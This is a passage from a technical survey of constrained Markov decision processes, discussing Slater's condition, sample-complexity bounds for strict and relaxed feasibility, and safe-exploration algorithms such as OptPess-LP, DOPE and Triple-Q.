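In convex optimisation, the usual reason to assume Slater's condition is to guarantee strong duality and a finite multiplier. The condition fails, for example, when we maximise x subject to −x² ≥ 0, because only x = 0 is feasible and it leaves no slack. If we allow the constraint to fall short by t, x can be as large as √t, a gain of 1/√t per unit of shortfall. This rate grows without bound as t shrinks, so no finite multiplier removes the incentive to violate the constraint.

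This cannot happen in a feasible CMDP with finitely many states and actions. Such a CMDP is a linear program with a bounded objective, so strong duality holds and a finite optimal multiplier exists, even if no policy is strictly feasible. Ding and colleagues state that strong duality follows from Slater's condition, which is correct, but feasibility is enough in the finite case. Vaswani and colleagues derive strong duality from the linear program alone.

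Slater's condition does add an explicit bound on the optimal multipliers. Suppose we keep the good action but replace the safe action with a reckless one that has reward 2 and constraint signal b − η, for some η > 0. Then ζ = 0 and D(λ) = max(1, 2 − λη), so every λ ≥ 1/η is optimal. Finite optimal multipliers exist, but they have no upper bound. The smallest is 1/η, which can be very large if η is small, and ζ can't be used to bound it because ζ is zero for every η.

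Slater's condition also provides room to tighten the constraint. In the example with the reckless action, any positive margin leaves no feasible policy. The same slack allows for estimation error when a learner plans with estimated dynamics. If the margin and the error in estimating C(σ) total at most ζ, then σ still meets the raised threshold in the estimated model, so the planner's problem is feasible. When ζ = 0, even a tiny estimation error can make a feasible problem look infeasible.

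### Several constraints

With M constraints, a policy π has slack Cᵢ(π) − bᵢ in each constraint i, and ζ is the largest value of the smallest slack over all policies. Bai and colleagues therefore assume that a single occupancy measure has slack in every constraint, since a separate strictly feasible policy for each constraint is not enough.

Even if each constraint can be satisfied with slack by some policy, there may be no single policy that satisfies all of them with slack. Suppose a sensor must save power and deliver data, and in a single step it either transmits or stays silent. Silence earns 1 on the power signal and 0 on the delivery signal, and transmitting earns the reverse. Both thresholds are 1/2. Always staying silent has slack 1/2 in the power constraint, and always transmitting has slack 1/2 in the delivery constraint. But the only policy that satisfies both constraints is to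 transmit with probability 1/2, and it has no slack in either, so raising both thresholds by any amount makes the problem infeasible. Mixing the two extreme policies cannot create slack in both constraints, because the surplus of each only makes up for the shortfall of the other.

The mixing argument needs a policy σ that raises every constraint return at once. It is enough, and slightly easier, to find for each constraint a policy that satisfies all M constraints and has slack in that one. The equal mixture of these M policies then has slack in every constraint, at least 1/M times the smallest of the original slacks. Neither extreme policy in the sensor example qualifies, because each satisfies only one of the two constraints.

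When a single policy σ satisfies all M constraints with slack at least ζ, the number of constraints affects the bounds only through ζ, which an added constraint can lower but never raise. Raising all M thresholds by Δ still lowers the optimal reward by at most Δ/ζ of the reward range. Also, R* ≥ R(σ) + ζ Σᵢ λᵢ*, so the sum of the multipliers is at most 1/(ζ(1−γ)).

### What the learner has to know

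Papers that assume Slater's condition can mean three different things: that a strictly feasible policy exists, that the learner knows ζ or a lower bound on it, or that the learner knows a strictly feasible policy.

The mixing argument and the multiplier bound need only the existence of a strictly feasible policy, since σ appears only in the proofs. Ding and colleagues formally assume only that such a policy exists, but they call this assumption mild on the grounds that we usually know one in practice. That claim is plausible for some constraints, such as a sensor's power budget, which the sensor can meet by never transmitting. The claim is much less plausible when several requirements conflict, or when nobody yet knows which behaviour is safe.

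Setting the margin to about εζ(1−γ) requires a value for the slack ζ. The algorithm of Bai and colleagues takes the slack as an input, which they set to 0.2 in their experiment on a simulated queue. A lower bound on ζ is enough, because a policy with slack ζ also meets the condition for any smaller value. However, a bound ten times smaller than ζ makes the margin ten times smaller, which requires about a hundred times as many samples.

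Overestimating ζ is more dangerous. Suppose ζ is 0.01 in the problem with the good and the safe action, but the learner uses 0.1. To lose at most 0.05, it chooses a margin of 0.005, but it actually loses 0.5. Worse, an algorithm that limits its multiplier to twice the bound implied by 0.1 would never raise it above 20, while the multiplier must reach 100 to make the safe action worth choosing. The algorithm would keep choosing the good action and get no margin.

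The learner may be able to estimate ζ instead. Vaswani and colleagues list ζ among their algorithm's inputs, but state that an estimate within a factor of 2 is enough and that getting one with a simulator takes about SA/((1−γ)³ζ²) additional samples. One way to get such an estimate is to maximise the constraint return in the estimated model, subtract b, and keep sampling until the result is several times larger than the possible error, which never happens if ζ = 0.

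The same calculation produces a policy with nearly the maximum slack. So with a simulator, the three assumptions differ mainly in how many samples the learner needs, because infeasible policies do no damage there and the learner can find out what it did not know at the start.

That is no longer true if every episode of learning has to be feasible. The learner has to choose its first policy before it has any data, and it cannot identify a feasible one from ζ alone. If one of two actions has slack 0.1 and the other has slack −0.1, a learner that knows only that ζ = 0.1 still has to guess. This is why Liu, Zhou and colleagues, and Zuo and Stradi, assume a known strictly feasible policy for their guarantees that hold in every episode. A learner with such a policy does not need to know ζ in advance. It can play the policy repeatedly, estimate its slack from the observed returns, and use a cautious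 version of that estimate as a lower bound on ζ.

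## How many more samples exact feasibility needs

Learning a CMDP takes more samples when the returned policy must meet the threshold b instead of b − ε, and the number of extra samples grows as the Slater constant ζ shrinks. This is because two problems, even with only one step, can look almost identical to the learner although no policy is acceptable in both.

### Two worlds that no single policy suits

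In the earlier problem, the safe action has reward 0 and constraint signal b + ζ, and the good action has reward 1. Suppose the good action's average constraint signal is b in World 1 and b − η in World 2, for some small η > 0, and the learner does not know which world it is in. Each sample of the good action gives a signal of 1 with probability equal to that average, and 0 otherwise. (In most papers, the learner knows the signals. The good action then leads at random to a state with signal 1 or a state with signal 0, and the unknown probability is part of the dynamics.) The Slater constant is ζ in both worlds because the safe action is the same in both.

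Let w be the probability of taking the good action. In World 1, always taking it is feasible and earns 1, so an ε-optimal policy needs

w ≥ 1 − ε.

In World 2, the constraint return is b + ζ − w(ζ + η), so a feasible policy needs

w ≤ ζ/(ζ + η).

No w meets both requirements once ζ/(ζ + η) is below 1 − ε, which happens when

η > ζε/(1 − ε).

With ζ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.0053. If the good action falls short by more than that in World 2, the learner has to find out which world it is in.

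Suppose that a learner returns an acceptable policy with probability at least 1 − δ in each world. It then chooses w ≥ 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ in World 1 and at most δ in World 2, so its choice of w works as a statistical test between the worlds. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality limits how reliable any such test can be. With n samples of the good action, the two error probabilities add up to at least ½e^(−nD), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of one sample differs between the worlds. For b = 1/2, D is about 2η². It follows that 2δ ≥ ½e^(−2nη²), or

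n ≥ ln(1/(4δ)) / (2η²).

Samples of the safe action do not help, because it behaves identically in both worlds.

The learner therefore needs on the order of 1/η² samples, or about 36,000 at the smallest conflicting gap. For δ = 0.05, the inequality gives a minimum of about 29,000. A simple test that compares the average signal with b − η/2 needs about 98,000.

Relaxed feasibility permits a constraint return of b − ε, so World 2 now allows any w up to (ζ + ε)/(ζ + η). The conflict with World 1 begins only when η exceeds ε(1 + ζ)/(1 − ε), which is about 0.058. Because this threshold is close to ε, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε² = 400 samples, about a ninetieth of the number for strict feasibility.

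The learner needs these samples to achieve near-optimal reward and exact feasibility together. Zero violation alone would require no samples here, since always taking the safe action is feasible in both worlds. A learner that knows η but not the world could also choose w = ζ/(ζ + η), which is feasible in both, but it would lose η/(ζ + η) of reward in World 1.

### The theorems for discounted problems

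Vaswani and colleagues prove the corresponding results for discounted CMDPs with a generative model. For relaxed feasibility, the number of samples that suffices is of order

SA/((1−γ)³ε²),

up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better in general, because an ordinary Markov decision process is a CMDP whose constraint every policy satisfies, and this is already the lower bound for ordinary processes. The best earlier bound for an algorithm that estimates the dynamics had S² in place of S.

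For strict feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues prove an upper bound and a lower bound that are both of order

SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²),

again up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound holds for small enough ε and δ and for γ close enough to 1.

The strict rate is 1/((1−γ)ζ)² times the relaxed rate. Since returns lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), the product (1−γ)ζ is the Slater constant as a fraction of that range. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 5, this fraction is 0.05, so the strict rate is 400 times the relaxed one. For ε = 1, the learner needs on the order of a million samples per state-action pair under relaxed feasibility and 400 million under strict feasibility, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

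The relaxed rate does not depend on ζ, although the multiplier may be very large when ζ is small. The learner can lower the threshold in its estimated model by a fraction of ε. The original optimal policy then stays feasible in that model despite the estimation error, so the learner does not sacrifice reward for a safety margin. Lowering the threshold also creates slack of order ε, which limits the multiplier to order 1/(ε(1−γ)). A multiplier that large requires more rounds of planning, up to order 1/((1−γ)⁴ε⁴) in the analysis, but the number of samples depends on it only logarithmically.

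Under strict feasibility the learner has to raise the threshold instead. By the mixing argument, it can afford a margin of order

ε′ = ε(1−γ)ζ,

and it has to estimate the constraint return about that accurately. Putting ε′ in place of ε in the relaxed rate gives the strict one.

If the learner also has to estimate ζ, the additional samples never exceed the strict rate, because ε is at most 1/(1−γ). In the example with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, estimating ζ adds 1/10,000 as many samples as the strict rate.

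### The hard instance

The upper bound might reflect a weakness of one algorithm, so the lower bound needs a family of CMDPs that are hard for every algorithm. Vaswani and colleagues first explain the idea with two actions. One has reward 1/(1−γ) and constraint return b − ζ, and the other has reward 0 and constraint return b + ζ. The best policy takes each with probability 1/2. If the learner underestimates the second action's constraint return by a small amount e, it takes that action with probability about 1/2 + e/(4ζ) and loses about e/(4ζ(1−γ)) of reward. The loss in reward is therefore larger than the error in the constraint return by a factor of order 1/(ζ(1−γ)).

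The full construction embeds this pair of choices in a large CMDP. A binary tree of deterministic moves leads from the start to S + 1 gates. At each gate the decision-maker can go right, to a safe state with no reward and a constraint return of b + ζ, or left, to a productive state. The productive state gives a reward of 1 and a modest constraint signal at each step until the process leaves it, after which there is no further reward or signal. The constraint return from going left is below b by an amount comparable to ζ, so the best policy has to mix left and right.

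Each action in a productive state has its own probability of staying there. In the base problem, the productive state behind gate 0 has a single action, and its probability of staying is slightly higher than that of any action behind the other gates, so the best policy always uses gate 0. In each of the SA alternative problems, one action behind another gate has a slightly higher probability still, which raises its constraint return by an amount of order ε′.

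That action also earns about ε′ more reward directly, which is negligible. But its higher constraint return lets the decision-maker go left more often, which adds more than ε to the reward. A learner that misses the action and keeps using gate 0 still satisfies the constraint, because nothing behind gate 0 has changed, but it fails because its reward is too low. In World 2 above, by contrast, a careless learner violates the constraint. Under relaxed feasibility the hidden action would not matter, since the learner could use its allowance of ε to go left more often at gate 0.

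The first three horizon factors come from how hard it is to detect a longer stay. The process remains in a productive state for about 1/(1−γ) steps, and a change of α in the probability of staying changes the return by about α/(1−γ)². A difference of ε′ in return therefore corresponds to a difference of about (1−γ)²ε′ in probability. Departures are rare, so each sample has a variance of only about 1−γ, and the number of samples needed to detect the difference is about

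(1−γ)/((1−γ)²ε′)² = 1/((1−γ)³ε′²).

The other two factors come from ε′ = ε(1−γ)ζ. The learner has to sample each of the SA actions this many times, because any of them could be the better one. With γ = 0.99, ζ = 5 and ε = 1, ε′ is 0.05, and the learner has to detect a difference of 0.000005 in a staying probability. That takes 0.01/0.000005² = 400 million samples per action, the same figure as before.

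### Papers that rescale returns

The rates look quite different in papers that use normalised returns, because ε and ζ are then 1−γ times their ordinary values. Bai and colleagues, for example, have a strict bound of order SA/((1−γ)²ε²ζ²), which appears to beat the lower bound's fifth power of 1/(1−γ) only because of this scaling. Substituting (1−γ)ε and (1−γ)ζ gives SA/((1−γ)⁶ε²ζ²), as Vaswani and colleagues point out. This is worse than the bound of Vaswani and colleagues by a factor of 1/(1−γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99.

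On the normalised scale, the rates of Vaswani and colleagues become SA/((1−γ)ε²) for relaxed feasibility and SA/((1−γ)ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility, so they differ only by a factor of 1/ζ². On the ordinary scale, strict feasibility also adds two horizon factors, because a fixed ζ is a smaller share of the range of returns when the horizon is longer. For example, a slack of 5 is 5% of the range when γ = 0.99 but 0.5% when γ = 0.999.

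### Several constraints

*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues to d constraints. Its upper bounds on the number of samples are dSA/((1−γ)³ε²) for relaxed feasibility and d³SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. At least one factor of d comes from the method of proof, because the algorithm rounds its d multipliers to a grid, the number of grid points grows exponentially with d, and the bound includes the logarithm of that number.

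The cubic growth in the number of constraints, d, is probably unnecessary, because the bound on the reward lost to a margin depends on d only through ζ. Buckley and colleagues also list Bai and colleagues' strict bound with a single factor of d. On the ordinary scale, ignoring logarithms, that bound is smaller than the cubic one when d² exceeds 1/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99, this means more than 10 constraints.

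### Long-run averages

Discounting gives the distant future almost no weight, which is wrong for a system that should run indefinitely. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, instead use the average reward and average constraint signal per step over an infinite run. Both averages lie between 0 and 1. Two other measures of time replace the horizon 1/(1−γ), which doesn't exist without a discount factor.

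The bias span H measures how much the starting state affects the total signal. For each starting state, we subtract the long-run average from the expected signal at each step and add up the differences. H is the largest of these sums minus the smallest. For example, suppose a process moves between a state that earns 1 and a state that earns 0, leaving each with probability 0.01 per step. The long-run average is 1/2 from either state, but the expected total is 50 higher when the process starts in the state that earns 1 than when it starts in the other, so H is 50.

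The transient time B is the expected number of steps, from the worst starting state, before the process reaches a state it will keep returning to. In the example, B is 0 because the process keeps returning to both states. If the process instead took 50 steps on average to settle permanently in one of two regions, B would be 50. In the theorems, H and B are bounds that hold for every deterministic policy, and H applies to both the reward and the constraint signal.

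Wei and colleagues give upper bounds of SA(B+H)/ε² samples for relaxed feasibility and SA(B+H)/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility, up to logarithmic factors. These are the normalised discounted rates with B + H in place of 1/(1−γ).

Wei and colleagues approximate the average-reward problem by a discounted one, but for strict feasibility they need 1/(1−γ) to be of order (B+H)/(εζ). With that value, the discounted rate would become SA(B+H)/(ε³ζ³), so choosing γ close to 1 is not enough to prove their upper bounds. They remove the extra factor by assuming a limit on how much discounted returns can vary under each deterministic policy, and the bounds hold only for problems that satisfy this assumption.

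The lower bounds for strict feasibility also differ in strength. Any learner, even one that chooses which state-action pairs to sample as it goes, needs on the order of SAH/(ε²ζ²) samples in the worst case. The hard problems again have slow components at the ends of a tree, with one action slightly altered. A larger bound, with B + H in place of H, matches the upper bound but applies only to learners that sample all pairs equally often. A learner that concentrates its samples on the pairs that matter might therefore need fewer extra samples when the transient time is long.

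### Learning by episodes

In their 2026 paper on online CMDPs, Liu and colleagues show that the rate is no worse in its main terms when the learner has no simulator and so can't choose which state-action pairs to sample. With H now denoting the episode length, their algorithm returns an acceptable policy after about SAH³/ε² episodes under relaxed feasibility and about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) under strict feasibility. These guarantees apply only to the returned policy, and some of the policies used to gather the data may have been infeasible.

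The two rates differ by a factor of (H/ζ)². Returns lie between 0 and H, so this factor is again the inverse square of the slack as a fraction of the range. With S = 20, A = 5, H = 10, ε = 0.5 and ζ = 1, the rates are 400,000 and 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

These numbers count episodes, each containing H transitions. The dynamics may change from step to step, so the learner has to estimate SAH sets of transition probabilities rather than SA. The H samples per episode cancel this extra factor of H, so the powers of H look the same as the powers of 1/(1−γ) with a simulator.

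The relaxed rate matches a known lower bound for ordinary episodic problems. For the strict rate, Liu and colleagues rely on a lower bound that Vaswani and colleagues proved for discounted problems with a simulator. A simulator can generate episodes, so an episodic algorithm that beat this bound would also give a simulator algorithm that did. The reduction is sound but leaves a small gap, because the discounted bound counts transitions under dynamics that do not change over time. Replacing 1/(1−γ) by H gives SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) transitions, or only SAH⁴/(ε²ζ²) episodes. Recovering the missing factor of H requires a hard instance whose dynamics change from step to step. Such an instance very likely exists, because changing dynamics add the same factor in problems without constraints, but Liu and colleagues state the conversion without constructing one.

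### The rates side by side

All the rates in the table are upper bounds and omit constants and logarithmic factors. The fourth column gives the scale for both ε and ζ.

| Problem | Source | Data counted | Range of returns | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discounted, one constraint | Vaswani and colleagues | Simulator samples | 0 to 1/(1−γ) | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
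| The same, normalised | Vaswani and colleagues, converted | Simulator samples | 0 to 1 | SA/((1−γ)ε²) | SA/((1−γ)ε²ζ²) |
| Discounted, normalised | Bai and colleagues | Simulator samples | 0 to 1 | SA/((1−γ)²ε²ζ²) | SA/((1−γ)²ε²ζ²) |
| Discounted, d constraints | Buckley and colleagues | Simulator samples | 0 to 1/(1−γ) | dSA/((1−γ)³ε²) | d³SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| Long-run average, H = bias span | Wei and colleagues | Simulator samples | 0 to 1 | SA(B+H)/ε² | SA(B+H)/(ε²ζ²) |
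| Episodic, H = episode length | Liu and colleagues | Episodes | 0 to H | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |

### Problems easier than the worst case

The lower bounds show that some CMDPs with a given ζ need this many samples. Many others with the same ζ need far fewer, because ζ measures only the largest possible slack, not how much reward a policy must give up to gain a little slack.

The learner needs far fewer samples if both worlds also include the cautious action from the earlier example, which has reward 0.9 and constraint signal b + 0.05. With ζ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05 as before, a policy that takes the good and cautious actions half the time each earns 0.95, so it is ε-optimal in both worlds. In World 2 its constraint return is b + (0.05 − η)/2, which is at least b when η is at most 0.05. The learner now has to distinguish the worlds only when the gap exceeds 0.05, which takes on the order of 400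 samples instead of 36,000 with the same ζ.

In such cases the multiplier itself matters, not the upper bound that ζ gives. The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues sets its margin and its number of samples from ζ in advance, so it does not benefit when the true multiplier is much smaller than the bound. A learner could in principle estimate the multiplier from its model and choose a larger margin, but it would also have to allow for errors in that estimate.

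The constraint may also not bind. If the good action's average signal is b + 0.05, always taking it is optimal and leaves slack. On the order of 400 samples are enough to confirm that it is feasible, however small ε is. Similarly, the factor SA assumes that every action might be the hidden better one. If most actions are clearly bad, a learner can rule them out quickly and use its samples on the rest.

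The dependence on 1/ε² is harder to avoid. Jiang and Ye (2024), cited by Liu and colleagues, claim in their title a sample complexity of order 1/ε for CMDPs. This rate must depend on features of the particular problem. It cannot hold uniformly over all CMDPs, because even ordinary Markov decision processes need on the order of 1/ε² samples in the worst case.

Strict feasibility with high probability can require on the order of 1/ε² samples even in a problem that is not close to degenerate. In the earlier example with a good and a safe action and ζ = 0.1, suppose the good action's average signal is b − 0.05. The safe action has ample slack, and the two actions are easy to tell apart. The best policy takes the good action with probability 2/3, and an ε-optimal policy takes it with probability at least 2/3 − ε. If the true average were lower by a small amount e, feasibility would limit that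 probability to 0.1/(0.15 + e), or about 2/3 − 4.4e. Once e exceeds roughly ε/4.4, no policy meets both requirements, so a learner that has to be right in both cases needs on the order of 20/ε² samples to find out how often it can take the good action.

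## Meeting the constraint in every episode of learning

When a learner gathers data by acting in the real environment, the policies it uses while learning may also have to reach the threshold b. This requirement is stronger than returning a feasible policy at the end, because the learner has to start choosing policies before it knows anything about the dynamics.

### The first policy

Knowing ζ is not enough to identify a feasible first policy, and mixing the available actions may not produce one. Suppose one of two actions has slack 0.1 and the other −0.2, and the learner does not know which is which. A feasible policy takes the better action with probability at least 2/3. No policy gives both actions that much probability, so every first policy is infeasible in at least one of the two cases. Choosing the first policy at random doesn't help, because it is then infeasible with probability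 at least 1/2 in one of the cases. If only the returned policy had to be feasible, the learner could try both actions until it could tell them apart.

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, therefore call it necessary to know a safe policy in advance. The algorithms below that guarantee feasibility in every episode all begin with a known strictly feasible policy π⁰. Its slack is

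d = C(π⁰) − b,

which is at most the Slater constant ζ and can be much smaller.

If the learner plays only π⁰ until it knows the dynamics, it may never try the actions that a better policy needs. The slack d allows it to try them without violating the constraint. Because the signals are between 0 and 1, any policy has a constraint return of at least 0. If the learner follows an untested policy with probability p and π⁰ otherwise, the constraint return is therefore at least (1 − p)(b + d), which meets the threshold b when p ≤ d/(b + d). With b = 5 and d = 0.5, the learner can follow any policy with probability up to 1/11. With d = 0 and a positive threshold, it could not safely experiment.

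### OptPess-LP

Liu, Zhou and colleagues propose an algorithm called OptPess-LP for learning with zero constraint violation. It estimates the reward optimistically to encourage exploration and the constraint signal pessimistically to keep exploration safe.

Before each episode, the algorithm averages the rewards and constraint signals it has observed for each state-action pair at each step, and estimates the transition probabilities from their frequencies. Each estimate has a confidence width

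w = √(Z/N),

where N is the number of earlier visits (counted as 1 if there were none) and Z is a logarithmic factor. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the estimates are within w of the truth in all K episodes.

The pessimistic constraint signal is the estimated signal minus (1 + SH)w. The 1 covers the error in the signal. The SH covers the error in the dynamics, since each of the S next-state probabilities may be off by w, and reaching the wrong state can change the later return by up to H. If the confidence widths hold, every policy's pessimistic constraint return is at most its true constraint return, so any policy whose pessimistic return reaches b is feasible. These policies form the certified set.

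At first the penalties are so large that not even π⁰ is in the certified set. The algorithm still plays π⁰, which is known from the start to be feasible, until the pessimistic return of π⁰ exceeds b + d/2. The set then contains π⁰ and policies close to it, and the algorithm chooses the one with the highest optimistic reward. It finds this policy by solving a linear program over occupancy measures, as with known dynamics, but with estimated transition probabilities and one variable for each state, action and step.

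The set grows as data accumulates, but it can grow slowly. With S = 20, A = 5, H = 10, d = 1, δ = 0.05 and a billion episodes, the penalty for an action the learner has never tried is about 1,200, although no true return exceeds 10. A policy with an estimated slack of 0.5 can use such an action in only about one episode in 2,400.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that OptPess-LP plays, from the first episode to the last, is feasible.

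### Why the reward bonus depends on the slack

In an ordinary Markov decision process, an optimistic algorithm adds just enough reward to cover the estimation error. The best policy's estimated value is then at least its true value, and the chosen policy's estimated value is at least as high as the best policy's. If the chosen policy earns less than its estimate, the learner has visited states it knew little about, so its next estimates will be better.

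This reasoning does not apply directly to OptPess-LP, because the optimal policy π* may not be in the certified set. π* usually has no slack in the constraint, so even a small penalty excludes it. The estimated reward of the best certified policy could then be lower than the true reward of π*, and the algorithm might keep choosing that policy without exploring further.

Liu and colleagues solve this with the mixing argument, applied to the estimated model. Let u be the expected total width along a trajectory of π*. The pessimistic constraint return of π* is at least b − 2(1 + SH)u, while that of π⁰ is at least b + d/2. A mixture of the two is certified if it follows π* with probability

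κ = d / (d + 4(1 + SH)u).

The rest of the probability goes to π⁰, which might earn nothing. To make the mixture look at least as good as R*, the optimistic reward of π* has to exceed R* by a factor of 1/κ. The required excess is R* · 4(1 + SH)u/d, which is at most 4H(1 + SH)u/d. A bonus of αw per visit provides this excess if

α = 1 + SH + 4H(1 + SH)/d.

The first two terms cover estimation error, and the last covers the reward lost by mixing in π⁰. With S = 20 and H = 10, the bonus is 41 times the ordinary one when d = 1 and 401 times when d = 0.1.

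The regret bound follows from the size of the bonus. Since the chosen policy's optimistic reward is at least R*, its loss in an episode is at most the difference between its optimistic and true rewards. This is mainly α times the total width along its trajectories. Because widths shrink like 1/√N, their sum over K episodes is of order H√(SAK). Multiplying by α, which is of order SH²/d, gives the leading term of the bound:

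H³√(S³AK)/d + H⁵S³A/min(d, d²),

up to logarithmic factors. The second term includes the initial phase, in which the algorithm plays only π⁰. For d ≤ 1, that phase lasts at most about H⁴S³A/d² episodes.

In the example with d = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading term of the regret bound is 200,000√K and the initial phase may last 400 million episodes. Regret can never exceed HK = 10K, so the bound gives no information until K is about 400 million. The bound still shows that zero violation is compatible with regret of order √K, which was the open question.

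If the learner has to estimate d by playing π⁰, it can stop once the estimate is at least three times the possible error. Subtracting that possible error from the estimate then leaves at least d/2, so the leading term at most doubles.

### Learning without a feasible starting policy

Without π⁰, some violation is unavoidable, but it need not grow with the number of episodes. OptPess-PrimalDual, the second algorithm of Liu and colleagues, takes as input a slack d that some policy has, but not the policy itself. Before episode k it raises the threshold by a safety margin Δₖ of order H²√(S³A/k), and it uses a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the raised threshold. The multiplier increases when the estimated constraint return is below this threshold and decreases otherwise. The algorithm then computes each policy by ordinary dynamic programming, which takes much less computation than solving the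 linear program.

Both the reward estimate and the constraint estimate are optimistic, so only the margin Δₖ guards against violating the constraint. The total violation is at most the accumulated estimation error plus the final value of the multiplier, minus the sum of the margins. All three grow roughly like √K, but the constant in Δₖ is large enough that the margins eventually outweigh the other two, so the total violation is bounded by a constant independent of K. The regret bound has the same leading term as OptPess-LP's, because the reward lost to the margins is at most the sum of HΔₖ/d.

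The constant is large. A policy that meets the raised threshold is guaranteed to exist only once Δₖ is below d, and the analysis uses the stricter condition that Δₖ is below d/2. Reaching that point takes about H⁴S³A/d² episodes, again 400 million in the example. The bound on total violation is on the order of b times that number, so it allows the learner to miss the threshold badly in all of these episodes. The bound also covers only the signed sum of the violations.

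Triple-Q, by Wei and colleagues, needs neither a feasible policy nor the value of ζ. It estimates the reward and constraint return that follow each action, updating these estimates after every step, and does not estimate the dynamics. A third quantity, the virtual queue, grows when the constraint return of recent episodes falls short of b plus a margin, and shrinks otherwise. The algorithm chooses the action that maximizes the estimated reward plus the estimated constraint return times a weight proportional to the queue.

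Triple-Q guarantees zero violation only for the signed sum, so its early policies can be infeasible. The queue starts empty and changes only once every K^0.6 episodes, so the algorithm ignores the constraint for the first K^0.6 episodes, or about 4,000 if K is a million. Later episodes make up for the shortfall because the margin, of order √(SAH⁶)/K^0.2, raises their target above b. The theorem requires this margin to be at most ζ/2. Since K^0.2 grows so slowly, this condition accounts for much of the very large number of episodes the guarantee needs.

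A later algorithm, CV-OPS, instead keeps the positive violation below a constant. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) introduces the algorithm and distinguishes this target from two others, positive violation that grows more slowly than K and feasibility in every episode. CV-OPS first searches for a policy with slack of at least ζ/2, allowing violations during the search, and then learns safely from that policy. According to Zuo and Stradi, its positive violation is of order 1/ζ⁴, omitting other factors. A learner with no prior knowledge can therefore limit unsafe behavior to a bounded amount at the start, but that amount grows quickly as ζ shrinks.

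### Smaller penalties

Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP and found that it kept returning to π⁰ for long periods, and that its regret grew linearly over many episodes. This is consistent with the size of the penalties above. Their paper shares an author with the OptPess-LP paper.

The DOPE algorithm changes two things. First, its penalty takes into account that small transition probabilities are easier to estimate. After N visits, the error in a probability q is about √(q/N), and the sum of √q over S next states is at most √S, so the penalty for the dynamics is of order H√S instead of HS. With 20 states, that is about 4.5H instead of 20H. Second, DOPE lets the planner choose the most favourable dynamics within the confidence region, which further encourages exploration. The penalty is large enough to keep the true constraint return at or above b whichever dynamics the planner chooses.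 The leading term of the regret falls to H³S√(AK)/d, and DOPE clearly outperformed the earlier algorithms in the paper's simulations.

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reduces the bound by another factor of √H. DOPE sets its penalty as if an error in the dynamics could change the later return by H at every step, but the later return cannot be very uncertain at all H steps of an episode. The variances from the individual steps add up to the variance of the total return, which is at most H², rather than the H³ that would result if each step had variance H². The new algorithm, DOPE+, therefore replaces the main coefficient 2H in the penalty with 8√H and adds some smaller terms. The new coefficient is lower only for episodes of more than 16 steps, so the improvement matters mainly for long horizons.

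The same paper corrects a small flaw in DOPE. Part of the proof requires that the penalty never increase as data accumulates, but DOPE's penalty can. Replacing it with a slightly larger expression fixes the proof without changing the rate.

The leading term in the regret bound for DOPE+ is H^2.5·S√(AK)/d, where d is the starting policy's slack. If d is a fixed fraction of H, this becomes H^1.5·S√(AK), which is a factor of √S above the lower bound for problems without constraints, H^1.5·√(SAK). So in terms of these bounds, safe learning is nearly as fast as learning without a constraint when the starting policy has plenty of slack.

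All these algorithms keep separate estimates for every state, which is impractical when there are many states. Linear function approximation instead describes each state-action pair by a short list of features and assumes the dynamics are linear in them. Liu and colleagues cite an algorithm of this kind by Ding, Wei and colleagues, with regret and violation both of order mH³√K for m features. Liu, Li and Yang mention a later extension of positive-violation bounds to a linear setting, with results similar to those for small state spaces. The bounds in both results don't depend on the number of states, but neither result provides feasibility in every episode.

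### Rewards that change between episodes

So far the average rewards have stayed the same throughout learning. In the adversarial setting, the rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, while the dynamics and the average constraint signals stay fixed. For example, a delivery robot's jobs may change daily while its battery limit stays the same. The learner sees only the rewards along its own trajectory. Its regret is how much less it earns over all K episodes than the best single feasible policy would have earned.

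OptPess-LP's approach of choosing the best policy for the estimated rewards no longer works, because past rewards may say nothing about the next episode. S-OPS, from *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, instead adjusts a candidate policy gradually after each episode. The candidate only has to meet the constraint under optimistic estimates, so it may be infeasible. To compensate, the algorithm mixes it with π⁰. If the candidate's pessimistic constraint return is b − e, the algorithm follows π⁰ with probability

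λ = e/(e + d)

and the candidate otherwise. The mixture's constraint return is then at least λ(b + d) + (1 − λ)(b − e) = b. With e = 2 and d = 0.5, the algorithm follows π⁰ in 80% of such episodes.

This guarantee is a little weaker than OptPess-LP's because the random draw at the start of an episode counts as part of the policy. When the draw selects the candidate, the learner follows a policy that may itself be infeasible, which OptPess-LP never does. A memoryless policy with the same returns as the mixture exists, but computing it requires the true dynamics.

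The original regret bound for S-OPS was of order √K/d² for d below 1. Zuo and Stradi improve it to √K/d without changing the algorithm's basic method. The mixing formula implies λ = (1 − λ)e/d, where e is the estimated shortfall and 1 − λ is the probability of running the candidate. The reward lost because of the shortfall is therefore proportional to (1 − λ)e. Running the candidate also provides the data that reduces e. The earlier analysis did not use this link, so its bound had an extra factor of 1/d.

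### Finding a better starting policy

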